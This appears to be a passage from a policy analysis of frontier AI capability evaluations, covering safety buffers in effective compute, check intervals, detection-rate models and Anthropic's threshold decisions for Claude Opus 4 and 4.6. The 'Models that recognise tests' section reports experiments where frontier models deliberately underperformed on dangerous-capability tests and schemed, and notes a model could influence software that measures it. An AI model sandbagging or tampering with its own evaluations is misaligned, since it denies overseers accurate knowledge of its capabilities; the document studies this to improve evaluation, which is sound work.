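Even if confirmed, these gaps would not measure the gain over a whole training run. They might reflect a few weeks of post-training, whereas the largest gains of 2024 came when OpenAI first trained models to reason. The success rate on a complete cyberattack might also double while the average score moves by less than 2 points. The observed success rate did double between the Institute's two snapshots of Mythos Preview.

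A developer could settle much of this by publishing the scores of several snapshots from an old run, with their dates and the compute used for each. It would not need to reveal how it trained the model. If the scores included the 32-step attack, outsiders could see whether the model improved a few steps at a time or went from failure to success between two snapshots.

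## How large the safety buffer must be

In 2023, Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute, with a check at every 4x increase. Whether 6x was enough depends on what else happens between checks.

### What is left of a 6x buffer

Let A be the effective compute of a model at the alert level, so that the threshold is at 6A. Suppose a check finds a model just below A. No alarm sounds, training continues, and the next check comes at just under 4A. This time the model triggers the alarm, but most of the buffer has gone:

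6A / 4A = 1.5

Effective compute can grow by only another 1.5x before the model crosses the threshold. Anthropic left this margin by making the buffer larger than the interval between tests, so that training could continue while staff ran them.

The earlier 90-day run ends at 16 times the effective compute of the last tested model. If that model was just below the alert level, the new model reaches 4A on day 22.5 and the 6A threshold on day 33.75, so staff have 11 days to finish the check. If they need two weeks, the results arrive on day 36.5, when the model is at 6.5A, 8% past the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic set a target of about a month for the tests and the decision based on them. Thirty days after the check starts, the model in this example would be at 9.3A, or 1.6 times the threshold.

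The same 1.5x usually lasts longer, about six weeks at the average pace of 30x a year. It also lasts longer late in a run. If the model is instead just below the alert level on day 22.5, the alarm comes on day 90, and the developer would have to extend the run by 45 days to reach the threshold. The buffer therefore gives the fewest days of warning near the start of a large run.

The worst case is also fairly unlikely. If the alert first triggers on day 22.5, the alert level could be anywhere between the old model's effective compute and four times that amount. If every position in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, then in half of all cases effective compute can still grow more than 3x before the model reaches the threshold. The model crosses the threshold before a two-week check ends in only about 6% of cases, but before a 30-day check ends in 32%.

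### A buffer no larger than the interval

In May 2024, Google chose 6x for both the buffer and the interval. It wanted to be confident that a model would pass its tests before coming within 6x, or three months of fine-tuning, of a threshold. In the worst case, a model just below A at one check is next checked at 6A, which is the threshold. Any training during that check takes the model past the threshold. In the 90-day run, a two-week check that starts on day 33.75 ends when the model is at 8.5A, or 1.4 times the threshold.

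Google could have avoided this by stopping training whenever a check began, or by setting its alert level more than 6x below the threshold. Its wording allowed a larger buffer but did not require one. Google said it might pause development if a model reached the alert level before safeguards were ready, but by then the check would already have happened.

Another weakness of the buffer was that a model could gain both almost 6x in effective compute and almost three months of fine-tuning improvements between two checks. A buffer sized for only one of these gains would be too small.

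### Four things the buffer has to cover

The minimum size of a buffer can be written as a product:

B ≥ k × a × e × m

B is the buffer and k is the check interval, both expressed as multiples of effective compute. The factor a is the growth in effective compute while staff test the model and respond to the results. The factor e covers improvements in post-training and elicitation that arrive before the next check and aren't captured by the measure of effective compute. The factor m is a margin for measurement error. If effective compute doesn't grow during testing and response, no new techniques appear and the measurements are perfect, then a, e and m are all 1 and the buffer only has to equal the check interval.

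With a 6x buffer and a 4x interval, the other three factors can multiply to at most 1.5. A developer could just about stay within that limit. If it stops training during checks, a is 1. If post-training brings a steady 3x a year, as Anthropic informally estimated, it brings 1.3x in three months. This leaves 1.14x for m, so the developer can underestimate the model's effective compute by at most about 12%.

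The margin disappears if a measurement is less accurate than that. Staff can easily underestimate effective compute by 40% when they estimate it from the loss of an unfinished snapshot, as in the earlier example. A model that appears to be at 4A is then at 6.7A, already past the threshold.

A single post-training technique can increase the required buffer by more. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as a more than 5x increase in training compute would. If e is 5, the buffer has to be at least 4 × 5 = 20x, even with perfect measurements and no training during the check. The table also includes the growth during a two-week check that starts on day 22.5 of the 90-day run.

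| What the developer does | a | Buffer needed if e = 1 | Buffer needed if e = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops training when the check starts | 1.0 | 4x | 20x |
| Trains during the check and stops when the results trigger the alert | 1.6 | 6.5x | 32x |
| Trains during the check and for another 30 days while staff prepare safeguards | 3.0 | 12x | 59x |

Pausing at the alert keeps a at 1.6 however long the safeguards take to build. Without a pause, the buffer would also have to cover the preparation time, which nobody knows in advance. A promise to pause therefore partly substitutes for a larger buffer, provided the company can afford to keep it. Anthropic committed in 2023 to managing its plans and finances so that it could support a pause.

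However, a pause in pre-training does not limit e, because engineers can keep improving the agent software around the last snapshot, and outsiders can do the same for a released model. If the alert level is equally likely to be anywhere in the 4x range, a 5x technique that arrives between the two checks takes the model past the threshold 87% of the time, even if training stops during the check. A 6x buffer can cover steady improvements in post-training, but not a large one that arrives all at once alongside a new training run.

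Checking more often reduces the buffer needed by less than the formula seems to imply. With a 2x interval, the first check starts on day 11.25. If training continues during the check, the results arrive two weeks later at 4.5A, compared with 6.5A under the 4x interval. Halving the interval cuts the buffer by only about a third, because two weeks of training bring a larger multiple early in the run. If the developer stops training during checks, halving the interval halves the buffer, from 4x to 2x.

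### From a distance to a test score

The formula gives a distance in effective compute, but testers measure only scores. To set an alert level, they need to know what score a model with 6x less effective compute than one at the threshold would get. They have no model at the threshold to test, so they must extrapolate from weaker models.

Suppose a model at the threshold would pass 80% of a set of tasks, which is odds of 4 to 1. As effective compute grows, the odds rise. How fast they rise determines where the alert level should be:

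| Increase in the odds when effective compute doubles | Score of a model 6x below the threshold | Buffer created by a 50% pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 62% | 16x |
| 2x | 40% | 4x |
| 4x | 10% | 2x |

If a model's odds of success double with each doubling of compute, a 50% pass mark gives a 4x buffer, and testers who want 6x must lower the mark to 40%. If the odds quadruple instead, they must lower it to 10%, where a few lucky attempts could trigger a false alarm.

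Anthropic described the 50% pass mark on its autonomy tests as conservative, but did not explain why it should correspond to 6x. It also listed only five example tasks, so a model would trigger the alert by passing three of them. If the odds of passing double with each doubling of effective compute, going from two passes to three is equivalent to a 2.25x increase. A one-task difference would therefore exceed the 1.5x of room in the worst case.

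Other parts of the tests made the alarm sound earlier. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts would pass about half of the tasks, if the attempts are independent and the tasks equally hard. Anthropic also planned to raise the budget for each attempt to allow for known improvements that its staff had not yet implemented. This moves some of e from the buffer into the test itself, which is sensible because staff can test known techniques but can only guess at the effect of unknown ones.

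The tasks were also easier than the dangerous activities they represented. In one, the model had to set up a fake version of Anthropic's service to steal customers' access keys. Anthropic gave it a funded cloud-computing account because the test was not about getting past anti-bot measures. A model trying to survive on the open internet would have to get both the account and the money itself. A test without those obstacles should trigger earlier, but nobody can say how much earlier without knowing how hard the obstacles are for a model.

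Task length allows a rough estimate of the buffer. If effective compute grows 30x a year, a 6x increase takes 6.3 months. Over that time, METR's time horizon would grow 2.8x if it doubled every 131 days, or 4.5x if it doubled every 89 days. An alert based on eight-hour tasks would therefore come 6x in effective compute before the model could do tasks of 22 to 36 hours. This assumes that both trends continue together, and a developer would still have to decide whether surviving on the internet is more like a 20-hour task or a 200-hour one.

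In October 2024, a year after publishing the policy, Anthropic revised its view of what the two-to-eight-hour tasks, its main example of an alert level, indicated. It no longer believed that the abilities it had first considered would require the next level of safeguards, so it now treated the tasks as a reason for further tests and faster preparation. The original alert would have come too early, which is a safer error than coming too late.

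### Measuring how close a model is to success

Testers can distinguish between models that all fail the whole task by counting the steps each one completes, as in the 32-step attack. To set an alert level, they also need to know how far each model is from success.

A 2024 paper by Phuong and others on Google DeepMind's safety team addressed this problem. According to Dragan and colleagues, it described ways to assess how close a model was to succeeding at a task it still failed, and included expert forecasters' predictions about future capabilities. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of how to certify the risk from AI agents, summarises the two measures the paper introduced as estimates of success on the whole task based on milestones, and scores for expert help.

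The idea behind a milestone estimate is to divide a task into stages and measure each separately. Suppose a cyberattack has four stages, and the model gets through them 50%, 20%, 40% and 25% of the time when it starts each one from a prepared position. Its chance of completing the whole attack is the product:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.01

A model with a 1% chance of completing a task would fail all of ten full attempts about 90% of the time, so testers would learn little. If they test each stage of the task separately, twenty attempts per stage give them a usable estimate and show that the second stage is the hardest. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* points out that statisticians have estimated the probability of rare events this way since the 1950s.

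Phuong and others' version is Bayesian, so it combines the test results with a prior estimate of the success rate. This matters when a model never gets through a stage. Multiplying by a success rate of zero would imply that the attack is impossible, which 20 failures don't prove. If the testers began by treating every success rate as equally likely, then after 20 failures they would estimate the rate at about 5% and be 95% confident that it was below about 13%.

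Milestone estimates can still mislead. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* uses a similar method and warns that the prepared positions may differ from those a model would reach by itself. The attempts may also share a hidden cause of failure, in which case 20 attempts provide less evidence than they seem to. The paper's calculations also exclude routes that skip a milestone. In the example, a model that finds a shortcut past the second stage would have a 5% chance of success, five times the estimate.

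Phuong and others measured expert help in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so an expert who picks the right one of eight suggested next steps provides three bits. Suppose a model needs six bits of help over a whole task, while an older model with a quarter of the effective compute needed eight. Each doubling of effective compute has saved one bit. If that continues, the model will need no help after six more doublings, at 64 times its present effective compute. A model with 6x less effective compute than that would need about 2.6 bits, which testers can use as their alert level.

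The example shows that a developer defending a figure such as 6x needs both a score that changes before the model succeeds and results from several models with known effective compute. The estimated distance also depends heavily on the extrapolation. If each doubling saved two bits instead of one, the distance would be 8x rather than 64x. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* notes that other researchers have since analysed the bias and variance of both measures from Phuong and others as estimates of a probability.

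### Why Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer

Anthropic did not establish the buffer in all of its own tests. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that its tests in one unnamed domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". Staff could not confidently predict the size of a buffer with the techniques they had, so they relied on observations and rough predictions.

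Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and said that numerical predictions might become necessary later. This was a reasonable argument for the models of that year, because if each new model is only somewhat better than the last, testers can see that a threshold is near without measuring the exact distance to it. But OpenAI had released o1-preview a month earlier, and extrapolating from the smooth scaling of pre-training would not have predicted its gains from reasoning training.

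The new policy replaced the fixed buffer with the informal forecast that each full assessment had to include. Anthropic still aimed to set a numerical buffer, but thought the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large it should be.

When a model was just short of a threshold, the policy also let the executive in charge limit further training to less than the usual 4x growth in effective compute until stronger safeguards were in place. If staff believe that a model is 3x below a threshold, expect a 1.3x gain from post-training and could be wrong by 1.5x, then by the formula effective compute can grow by at most 3 / (1.3 × 1.5), or about 1.5x, before the next check. This assumes that training stops during the check.

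Testers still had to leave headroom for improvements others might make to a model. Anthropic wanted to allow for customers who fine-tuned it through Anthropic's own products and for thieves who improved it in the months after a check, but acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate. The policy therefore still needed e after the 6x was removed, but outsiders no longer had a figure to compare with the gains they could observe.

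### What faster progress does to the buffer

Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives an example of AI progress doubling in speed. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3x in a year, effective compute grows 9x. At twice that rate, two such years fit into one and effective compute grows 81x. The example illustrates a definition and does not report measurements, but it shows how quickly a fixed buffer can become too small.

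Growth over six months is the square root of growth over a year. At 9x a year, effective compute grows 3x in six months, which a 6x buffer covers. At 81x a year, it grows 9x in six months, and a model just below the alert level at one check would be at about 1.5 times the threshold by the next. The table also shows the central estimate of 30x a year and the result of doubling that pace.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Growth in six months | Buffer needed with a 4x interval and a month-long check |
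|---|---|---|
| 9x | 3x | 4.8x |
| 30x | 5.5x | 5.3x |
| 81x | 9x | 5.8x |
| 900x (30x at double the pace) | 30x | 7.1x |

If the pace doubles, a developer that checks every six months needs the square of its original buffer. A developer that checks after each 4x increase needs a much smaller increase in its buffer, because its checks come sooner and the only extra growth happens during the tests. These figures leave out e and m, and they use the average pace, which is slower than the pace early in a large run.

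The bottom row may be closer to current conditions than it looks. At the faster pace METR estimated for Anthropic, effective compute would grow about 25x in six months, so a six-month calendar rule would need a buffer of at least 25x. A developer could instead keep a 6x buffer and check about every three months, but it would have to stop training during the checks, and the buffer would leave almost no room for gains from a new post-training technique.

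Google's April 2026 framework allows for this problem but does not specify the buffer's size. Google may run its early warning tests more often, or move an alert level, if the rate of progress suggests that the buffer is no longer adequate. That is the right adjustment, but it depends on staff noticing the change in pace in time. METR reached its estimate after the faster growth had already lasted most of a year.

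### What happens when the alarm sounds

A buffer only helps if the developer uses the time it provides. In 2023, Anthropic set out in advance what it would do when a model reached an alert level:

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| The stronger safeguards against theft are ready | Activate them, then continue training |
| They are not ready, and the alert level proves to be more than 6x below the threshold | Pause, build new tests and update the policy, then continue training |
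| They are not ready, and the model is close to the threshold | Pause until Anthropic has defined the next safety level and put its security measures in place |
| The model is already past the threshold | Lock down the weights, decide whether to delete them, investigate the failure and change the policy |
| A released model turns out to be more capable than the tests found | Stop offering it to new customers and look for serious risks in existing uses |

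The second row makes 6x an upper limit as well as a target, because Anthropic would replace a test that proved too cautious. To apply it, staff would need to estimate how far the model is from the threshold, and the company later said it could not make that kind of estimate with confidence. Suppose they believe the threshold is twice as far away as it is, and set the new alert level 6x below where they believe the threshold to be. The real buffer is then only 3x, less than the 4x interval. They would make this judgement while training was paused, when the company had the most to gain from deciding that the old test was too strict.

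Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually make it unnecessary to withdraw a released model. That is plausible for a single improvement. A model released just below the alert level has the full 6x buffer, so if its users discovered a 5x technique, it would still be slightly below the threshold. A second technique worth more than 1.2x would put it over the threshold. In an emergency, Anthropic planned to add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers.

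Deleting the weights after an overshoot was the most drastic of these responses. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic put temporary measures first, such as moving the weights to an isolated network that met the higher security standard. It would delete the weights only if no such measure was adequate, which it expected to be rare.

The larger the overshoot, the more training a company loses by deleting the weights. In the 90-day run with a two-week check, the model crosses the threshold on day 33.75 and staff find out on day 36.5. If they delete every snapshot from after the crossing and later resume from the last one before it, they lose less than three days of training. If a model crosses on day 30 and nobody notices until day 90, they lose two thirds of the run. In either case, staff would first have to test the older snapshots to find which were still below the threshold.

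## Tests that miss a crossing

The buffer calculations assumed that a check always detects what a model can do. But a model above the alert level may fail the tests, in which case the check raises no alert and training continues. How often this happens depends on the tests' sensitivity, which developers rarely try to measure.

### A formal model of imperfect tests

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) treats danger as a single scale, y, running from mild to severe. An AI system's true level at time t is y_t, which nobody can observe directly. The testers' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which a test detects the capability. Tests for levels above y_t always come back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

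The sensitivity of the tests is r(y), the rate of detection per unit of the scale around level y. Over a very short stretch of length du, the chance of a detection is r(u) × du. For the estimate to be no higher than some level ŷ, every test between ŷ and the true level must come back negative. Multiplying the chances of all those negative results gives the probability F(ŷ):

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y_t

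The integral adds up the sensitivity of all the tests that could have detected the system above ŷ. If the sensitivity is a constant, k, the formula becomes exp(−k × (y_t − ŷ)), and each unit of distance cuts the chance of a miss by the same proportion. Where a stretch of the scale has no tests, r is zero, so a system can move through it without becoming easier to detect.

With constant sensitivity, the average estimate ends up about 1/k below the true level. (The paper calls this bias positive, but its own formula, the estimate minus the truth, makes it negative.)

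### What the simulations found

In a simulation with illustrative numbers, Bova and colleagues modeled a system that gains one level of danger per time step, on a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. They compared two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, and then made both much weaker above level 6.

| Set-up | More sensitive tests | Less sensitive tests |
|---|---|---|
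| Equally sensitive at every level | Almost never miss the crossing; average delay 0.5 steps | Miss it just under 10% of the time; average delay 1.5 steps |
| Much weaker above level 6 | Miss it about 10% of the time; average delay just under 0.5 steps | Miss it 40% of the time; average delay 1.27 steps |
| Much weaker above level 6, with the threshold higher than that | Miss it over 80% of the time | Miss it over 80% of the time |

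The delays are averages over only the crossings that the tests eventually detect. This is why the less sensitive tests in the second row seem faster, with an average delay of 1.27 steps instead of 1.5, even though they miss four times as many crossings. A developer that judged its tests by how quickly they had detected past crossings would also be ignoring the crossings they missed.

In the last row, quadrupling the sensitivity at low levels hardly helps, because the crossing happens where both sets of tests are weak. Concentrating the sensitivity at high levels fails too. When the researchers swapped the sensitivities so that the tests were weak below level 6, the average delay grew by about one step, and the estimate was far too low when the system reached the threshold.

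Bova and colleagues advise developers and governments to divide a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate of a system's capability and tests for more severe dangers. If they spend it all on tests just above the latest estimate, which is already too low, the new tests are too easy and the error grows. If they spend it all on tests at a distant threshold, nobody sees the system approaching it, and the developer may conclude that it has plenty of time.

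They also advise starting early, because a developer that delays has to spend more in less time and knows less about where on the scale to spend it. But competition discourages early spending. In another of their simulations, spending on new tests falls as the rewards for releasing a model grow. The early tests remain accurate for a while, and then the error jumps just past the threshold.

### A 6x buffer with imperfect tests

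To apply the formula to a safety buffer, let one unit of the scale be a doubling of effective compute and let r be 1. A model that has used up a whole 6x buffer is 2.58 doublings past the alert level. If staff test it at that moment, the chance that no alarm sounds is:

exp(−2.58) = 7.5%

For a 95% chance of detection, the model would have to be 3.0 doublings past the alert level, or about 8x.

But a developer that checks at every 4x will rarely test a model exactly at the threshold. The last check before the crossing falls between 1.5x and 6x past the alert level. If every position in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the model crosses the threshold without an alarm 24% of the time, even if training stops during every check. With the same buffer and interval, perfect tests would always raise an alarm before the crossing.

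| Detection rate per doubling | Chance of a miss at 6x past the alert level | Distance past the alert level for 95% detection | Chance of crossing without an alarm, with checks at every 4x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 64x | 47% |
| 1 | 7.5% | 8x | 24% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 2.8x | 8% |

Halving the interval to 2x, with r still at 1, would reduce the 24% to 13%. Keeping the 4x interval and doubling the sensitivity of the tests would reduce the 24% to 8%. On these numbers, a developer that can make only one of these changes should improve its tests. A developer with a 4x interval and an r of 1 would need a 32x buffer (4 × 8) to be 95% sure of an alarm before the crossing, wherever the checks fell.

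The value of 1 is an assumption. Bova and colleagues did not estimate r for any real set of tests, which they explain is hard because real testers combine several sets of tasks, their tests can produce false positives, and the rate of misses may change as models improve. A developer could roughly estimate r from its own records by comparing the first estimate for each old model with the best result anyone later got from the same weights. If the first estimates were two doublings too low on average, r would be about 0.5. The true value could be lower, since the later testers may also have missed something.

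### Whether a second check helps

Suppose checks take place when a model is 1.5x, 3x and 6x past the alert level, again with an r of 1. If the results were independent, the chance that all three missed the crossing would be 0.9%. In the formal model, it is 7.5%, the same as for the last check alone.

The difference arises because Bova and colleagues assume that a test that has failed to detect a capability at a given level will keep failing, however often staff repeat it. Under this assumption, new information comes only from tests that were previously too hard for the system or that staff have added since.

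In practice, misses probably have both random and systematic causes. Extra attempts help when a model got stuck in a loop and may finish the task next time, but not when it lacks a tool it needs. Checks on successive snapshots usually share their tasks, prompts and agent software, so a developer can't treat the checks as independent and multiply their chances of a miss.

Changing the tests between checks, or bringing in outside testers with their own methods, should therefore find more than repeating the old tests. The formal model overestimates how much new tests will find because it treats them as independent of the old ones, when a team that writes both may leave the same thing out of each.

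### Weak elicitation

In 2024, some of Anthropic's tests left out basic techniques, including chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N, in which testers keep the best of many answers. An attacker could use either without retraining the model. Anthropic judged the risk of having seriously underestimated the model's capabilities to be low and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

Davidson and colleagues estimated that chain of thought gives a gain of over 9x on many benchmarks. At that gain, a test that left out chain of thought would miss more than a 6x buffer could cover.

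Even with better procedures, tests can still understate what a model can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that on one automated test of AI research, an experimental version of the agent software more than doubled the performance of the standard version. Staff who had tried only the standard version would have recorded less than half the performance the model could reach on that test.

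Test results also depend on which snapshot of the model is tested. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, including some without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Some did better in biology and others in hacking or autonomous work, so the company used the highest score from any snapshot. But the slower tests, such as trials with human participants, used only one early snapshot. Anthropic relied on the automated tests to show that the released model was no more dangerous than that snapshot.

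Outside testers often have even less time. Bova and colleagues note that METR tested o1 with far fewer resources than its own example procedure called for. METR expected its results to be underestimates because it had too little time to improve the agent software.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity that accompanies it in Opus 4.6, the model cooperated with harmful instructions modestly more often, and most other results changed little.

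That experiment was mainly about how the model behaves. For a capability check, it would be worse if a model deliberately failed a task it could do. Bova and colleagues describe experiments by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI, where frontier models did this on tests of dangerous capabilities. The instructions gave each model a goal that doing badly on the test would help it achieve. Some models schemed even without strong encouragement to stick to the goal. The experiments show that models can underperform on purpose, but they are weaker evidence that models do so in ordinary capability checks.

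If more capable models are better at recognising tests, r falls as capability rises, which is when a developer most needs it to be high. More attempts would not help, because the model would recognise each one as a test. Training a model not to refuse removes one reason for a low score, but the model might still score low because it recognises the test.

Developers have also begun to use the models they are testing to run the tests. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to fix the software used to test it and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk, because it had found no sign that the model had dangerous aims. But it acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the software that measures it, and that hurried staff may accept changes they do not fully understand.

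### Tests that are too easy

Of the 228 tasks that METR used in 2026, only five take people 16 hours or longer. Even if a model succeeded at all five, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be as low as about 55%, at the 95% confidence level. METR could not tell from those tasks whether the model's time horizon was 20 hours or 100. In the formal model, r is close to zero beyond 16 hours, as in the simulations where the tests become much weaker above level 6.

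Opus 4.6 reached a similar limit in Anthropic's hacking tests. It solved nearly 100% of Cybench with 30 tries at each task, and Anthropic concluded that its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress in hacking. Most of Anthropic's automated tests for the more serious of its two biological thresholds were also no longer informative.

Unlike weak elicitation, a test that is too easy is a problem staff can see. Anthropic separates tests that can rule a capability out from tests that can rule it in. A low score on an easy rule-out test shows that the model is below the threshold, if the elicitation was good. A high score leaves open whether the model has crossed it, because the real task may be much harder than the test. Whether the developer misses a crossing then depends on what it does once the test can no longer rule the capability out.

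### Acting as though the model has crossed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required staff to provide strong evidence that a model lacked the dangerous skills and to check that a poor result was not caused by a flaw in the test. If they could not show that the model was sufficiently far below a threshold, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

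The company expected that this could happen long before a model was demonstrably close to a threshold. The rule helps when testers know they are unsure of a result, for example because the test is too easy, but not when staff trust a low score caused by a missing technique.

Anthropic applied the rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold was for helping people with basic technical backgrounds acquire weapons of mass destruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, had been far enough below it but had shown some improvement on tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic then decided to prepare stronger safeguards for its next top model before it knew whether that model would need them.

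Opus 4 did clearly better on some of those tasks, and some outside experts said it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether the model needed the stronger safeguards but could not rule this out. It also observed that determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model is to a threshold.

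The safeguards included separate AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of harmful information. Other safeguards limited how fast data could leave the computers holding the model's weights, to give staff more time to notice a theft. Anthropic said it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold.

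The blocking systems had moderate drawbacks. They used extra computing power and sometimes stopped legitimate requests, such as a biologist's harmless question. Customers bore these drawbacks unnecessarily if Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold, but if it had, Anthropic avoided releasing a dangerous model under safeguards designed for a weaker one while its staff were still analysing the results.

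In the worked example, r is 1, staff test continuously, and effective compute grows 30x a year. A developer that wants no more than a 5% chance of an unnoticed crossing has to act when its estimate comes within 8x of the threshold. Because estimates are on average one doubling too low, the model is then typically 4x below the threshold, and the safeguards start about five months before they are needed. Five months of false alarms from a blocking system seems reasonable when the danger is a biological attack, but would be harder to justify if the safeguard were a halt to training.

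### The decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Nine months later, Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 against the next two thresholds up. One was the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. The other was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works entirely remotely. The company decided the model had crossed neither, but said "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

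For the research threshold, the model scored roughly at the level below which Anthropic could easily rule the capability out. The company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence. The lowest answer employees could choose on the main question was a chance of less than 50% within three months, so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have produced the same unanimous result. Five employees had at first given higher answers, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. One never directly answered the question as intended.

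METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. But following up only the worrying answers can bias a result. Bova and colleagues had warned of this in general terms, describing developers who dismiss early warnings as false positives and then put their remaining effort into justifying the dismissal.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low. It based this partly on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports of such automation during months of public use. In a separate review of the risk that the model would sabotage its users or developer, METR (2026) said it would have been less confident without weeks of public use free of major incidents. A developer can collect evidence from public use only after it has released the model.

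Anthropic took a precaution that did not depend on the survey. If the model had crossed the research threshold, Anthropic would have needed security measures that were already in place and a written case that the risks from a model with harmful aims were acceptably low. The company wrote a sabotage risk report to that standard anyway and shared an unredacted version with METR.

Anthropic took no equivalent step for the weapons threshold. It said the evidence that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold was "less clear" than it would like. In an expert trial, the model was slightly less helpful than its predecessor, and its instructions still contained errors that would have made the procedure fail. But the company admitted that it had a limited understanding of the attackers and the capabilities they would need. If Anthropic had treated the threshold as crossed, it would probably have needed a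 higher level of security and safeguards against misuse, which version 2.2 of the policy had not yet specified.

This difference shows a weakness in the rule. The rule is simple to follow when the next safeguards are ready, as they were for Opus 4, or easy to produce, as a written report is. When they are neither, the developer has a strong reason to decide that its doubts are small enough. The policy required a model to be "sufficiently" far below a threshold but set no numerical limit on doubt. A developer could fix that by stating in advance the highest probability of a crossing that it would accept, such as 5%, and asking its experts for numerical estimates. METR recommended a similar change to the survey, with an option for a chance below 1%.

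### What a precaution hides

Adding safeguards early, without determining whether a model has crossed the threshold, also leaves a developer with no date for the crossing and no model that it knows to be at the threshold. Staff need such a model to work out what score corresponds to an alert level 6x below the threshold. They also need confirmed crossings to estimate how often their tests miss one.

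The loss is smaller than the harm from an unnoticed crossing, and the developer can recover much of it. Once the safeguards are in place, staff can finish the tests without a release deadline. The main obstacle is that the tests need the same specialists as the next model's check, and their result no longer changes what the developer has to do. A developer could commit to finishing the tests by a fixed date and publishing the result, including how far the first estimate was from the final one.

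## Fixed intervals or case-by-case judgement

A developer can set a trigger for capability checks in advance, such as a 4x increase in effective compute, or let its staff decide when a model has improved enough to need one. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all started with compute multiples and have since replaced them with looser wording.

### Three days late

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and reported that it had finished its latest round of checks three days after the three-month deadline. Version 2.0 of the policy, published the same month, extended the deadline to six months.

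If effective compute grows 30x a year, it rises by about 3% in three days, so the three-day delay did little harm. The change to the rule mattered more. The 4x rule still applied, but only to the pre-trained model, so gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools could go unchecked for twice as long.

According to the change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month schedule had forced teams to "prioritize conducting frequent evaluations over more comprehensive testing".

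The first-year review also found that staff had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones they considered better, although the old wording could be read as requiring a formal change to the policy first. Version 2.0 stopped naming the tests in advance because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each one.

In both cases, a fixed rule hindered better testing. But without a deadline, Anthropic could not have reported that it was three days late.

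### A quick screen before the full assessment

Under Version 2.2, from May 2025, staff first ran a quick check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to be fully assessed, meaning that it met either the 4x rule, measured on automated tests in risky subjects, or the six-month rule. If it met neither, Anthropic considered that "no further testing is necessary".

A model that met either condition went on to the full assessment. Staff had to identify the most plausible ways each danger could arise and test whether the model had the skills required. They also had to show that a realistic attacker could not get useful results from a version without safety training. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the thresholds. If they chose to release it, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit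 Trust, an independent body that elects board members.

With the screen, the scarce specialists assessed only models that had changed. Staff compared each model with the last one fully assessed, so a series of small changes would also eventually lead to a full assessment.

The policy let the officer order a full assessment early but not skip one that was due. Its numbers set the minimum schedule, and staff could use their judgement to add checks.

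### "Significantly more capable"

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it four more times by July. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report "every 3-6 months". Between reports, Anthropic must also publish an analysis of any model it releases and judges to be "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. A similar rule covers some models Anthropic uses only internally.

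The policy doesn't define "significantly" and no longer uses a compute multiple as a trigger. The 4x rule and the 6x buffer appear only in the history of changes.

Version 3.4 still appears to have been current in mid-November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found that the latest entry on Anthropic's policy page was its August Risk Report. Another revision may follow, since UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of new models.

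The policy doesn't define "significant", so staff could follow it with very different thresholds. Suppose a developer's models gain 29 points a year on a capability index, the recent pace that dprkay read from METR's chart, and a new model comes out every 50 days, about 4 points above the last. If staff treat 5 points as significant, the second model needs its own analysis, on day 100. If they treat 10 points as significant, the third model is the first to need one, on day 150. At 15 points, the regular six-month report comes before any model needs its own analysis, so the extra rule has no effect.

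### A report is not a test

The policy does not say how recent the test results in a Risk Report must be. The report describes Anthropic's models as they stood on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication and must include results for each model, but those results can be older. Anthropic could test a model at its release in September and report the same results in February, although users might have found better ways to bring out its abilities in the meantime. Version 2.2 of the policy would have required a new full assessment after six months of such improvements.

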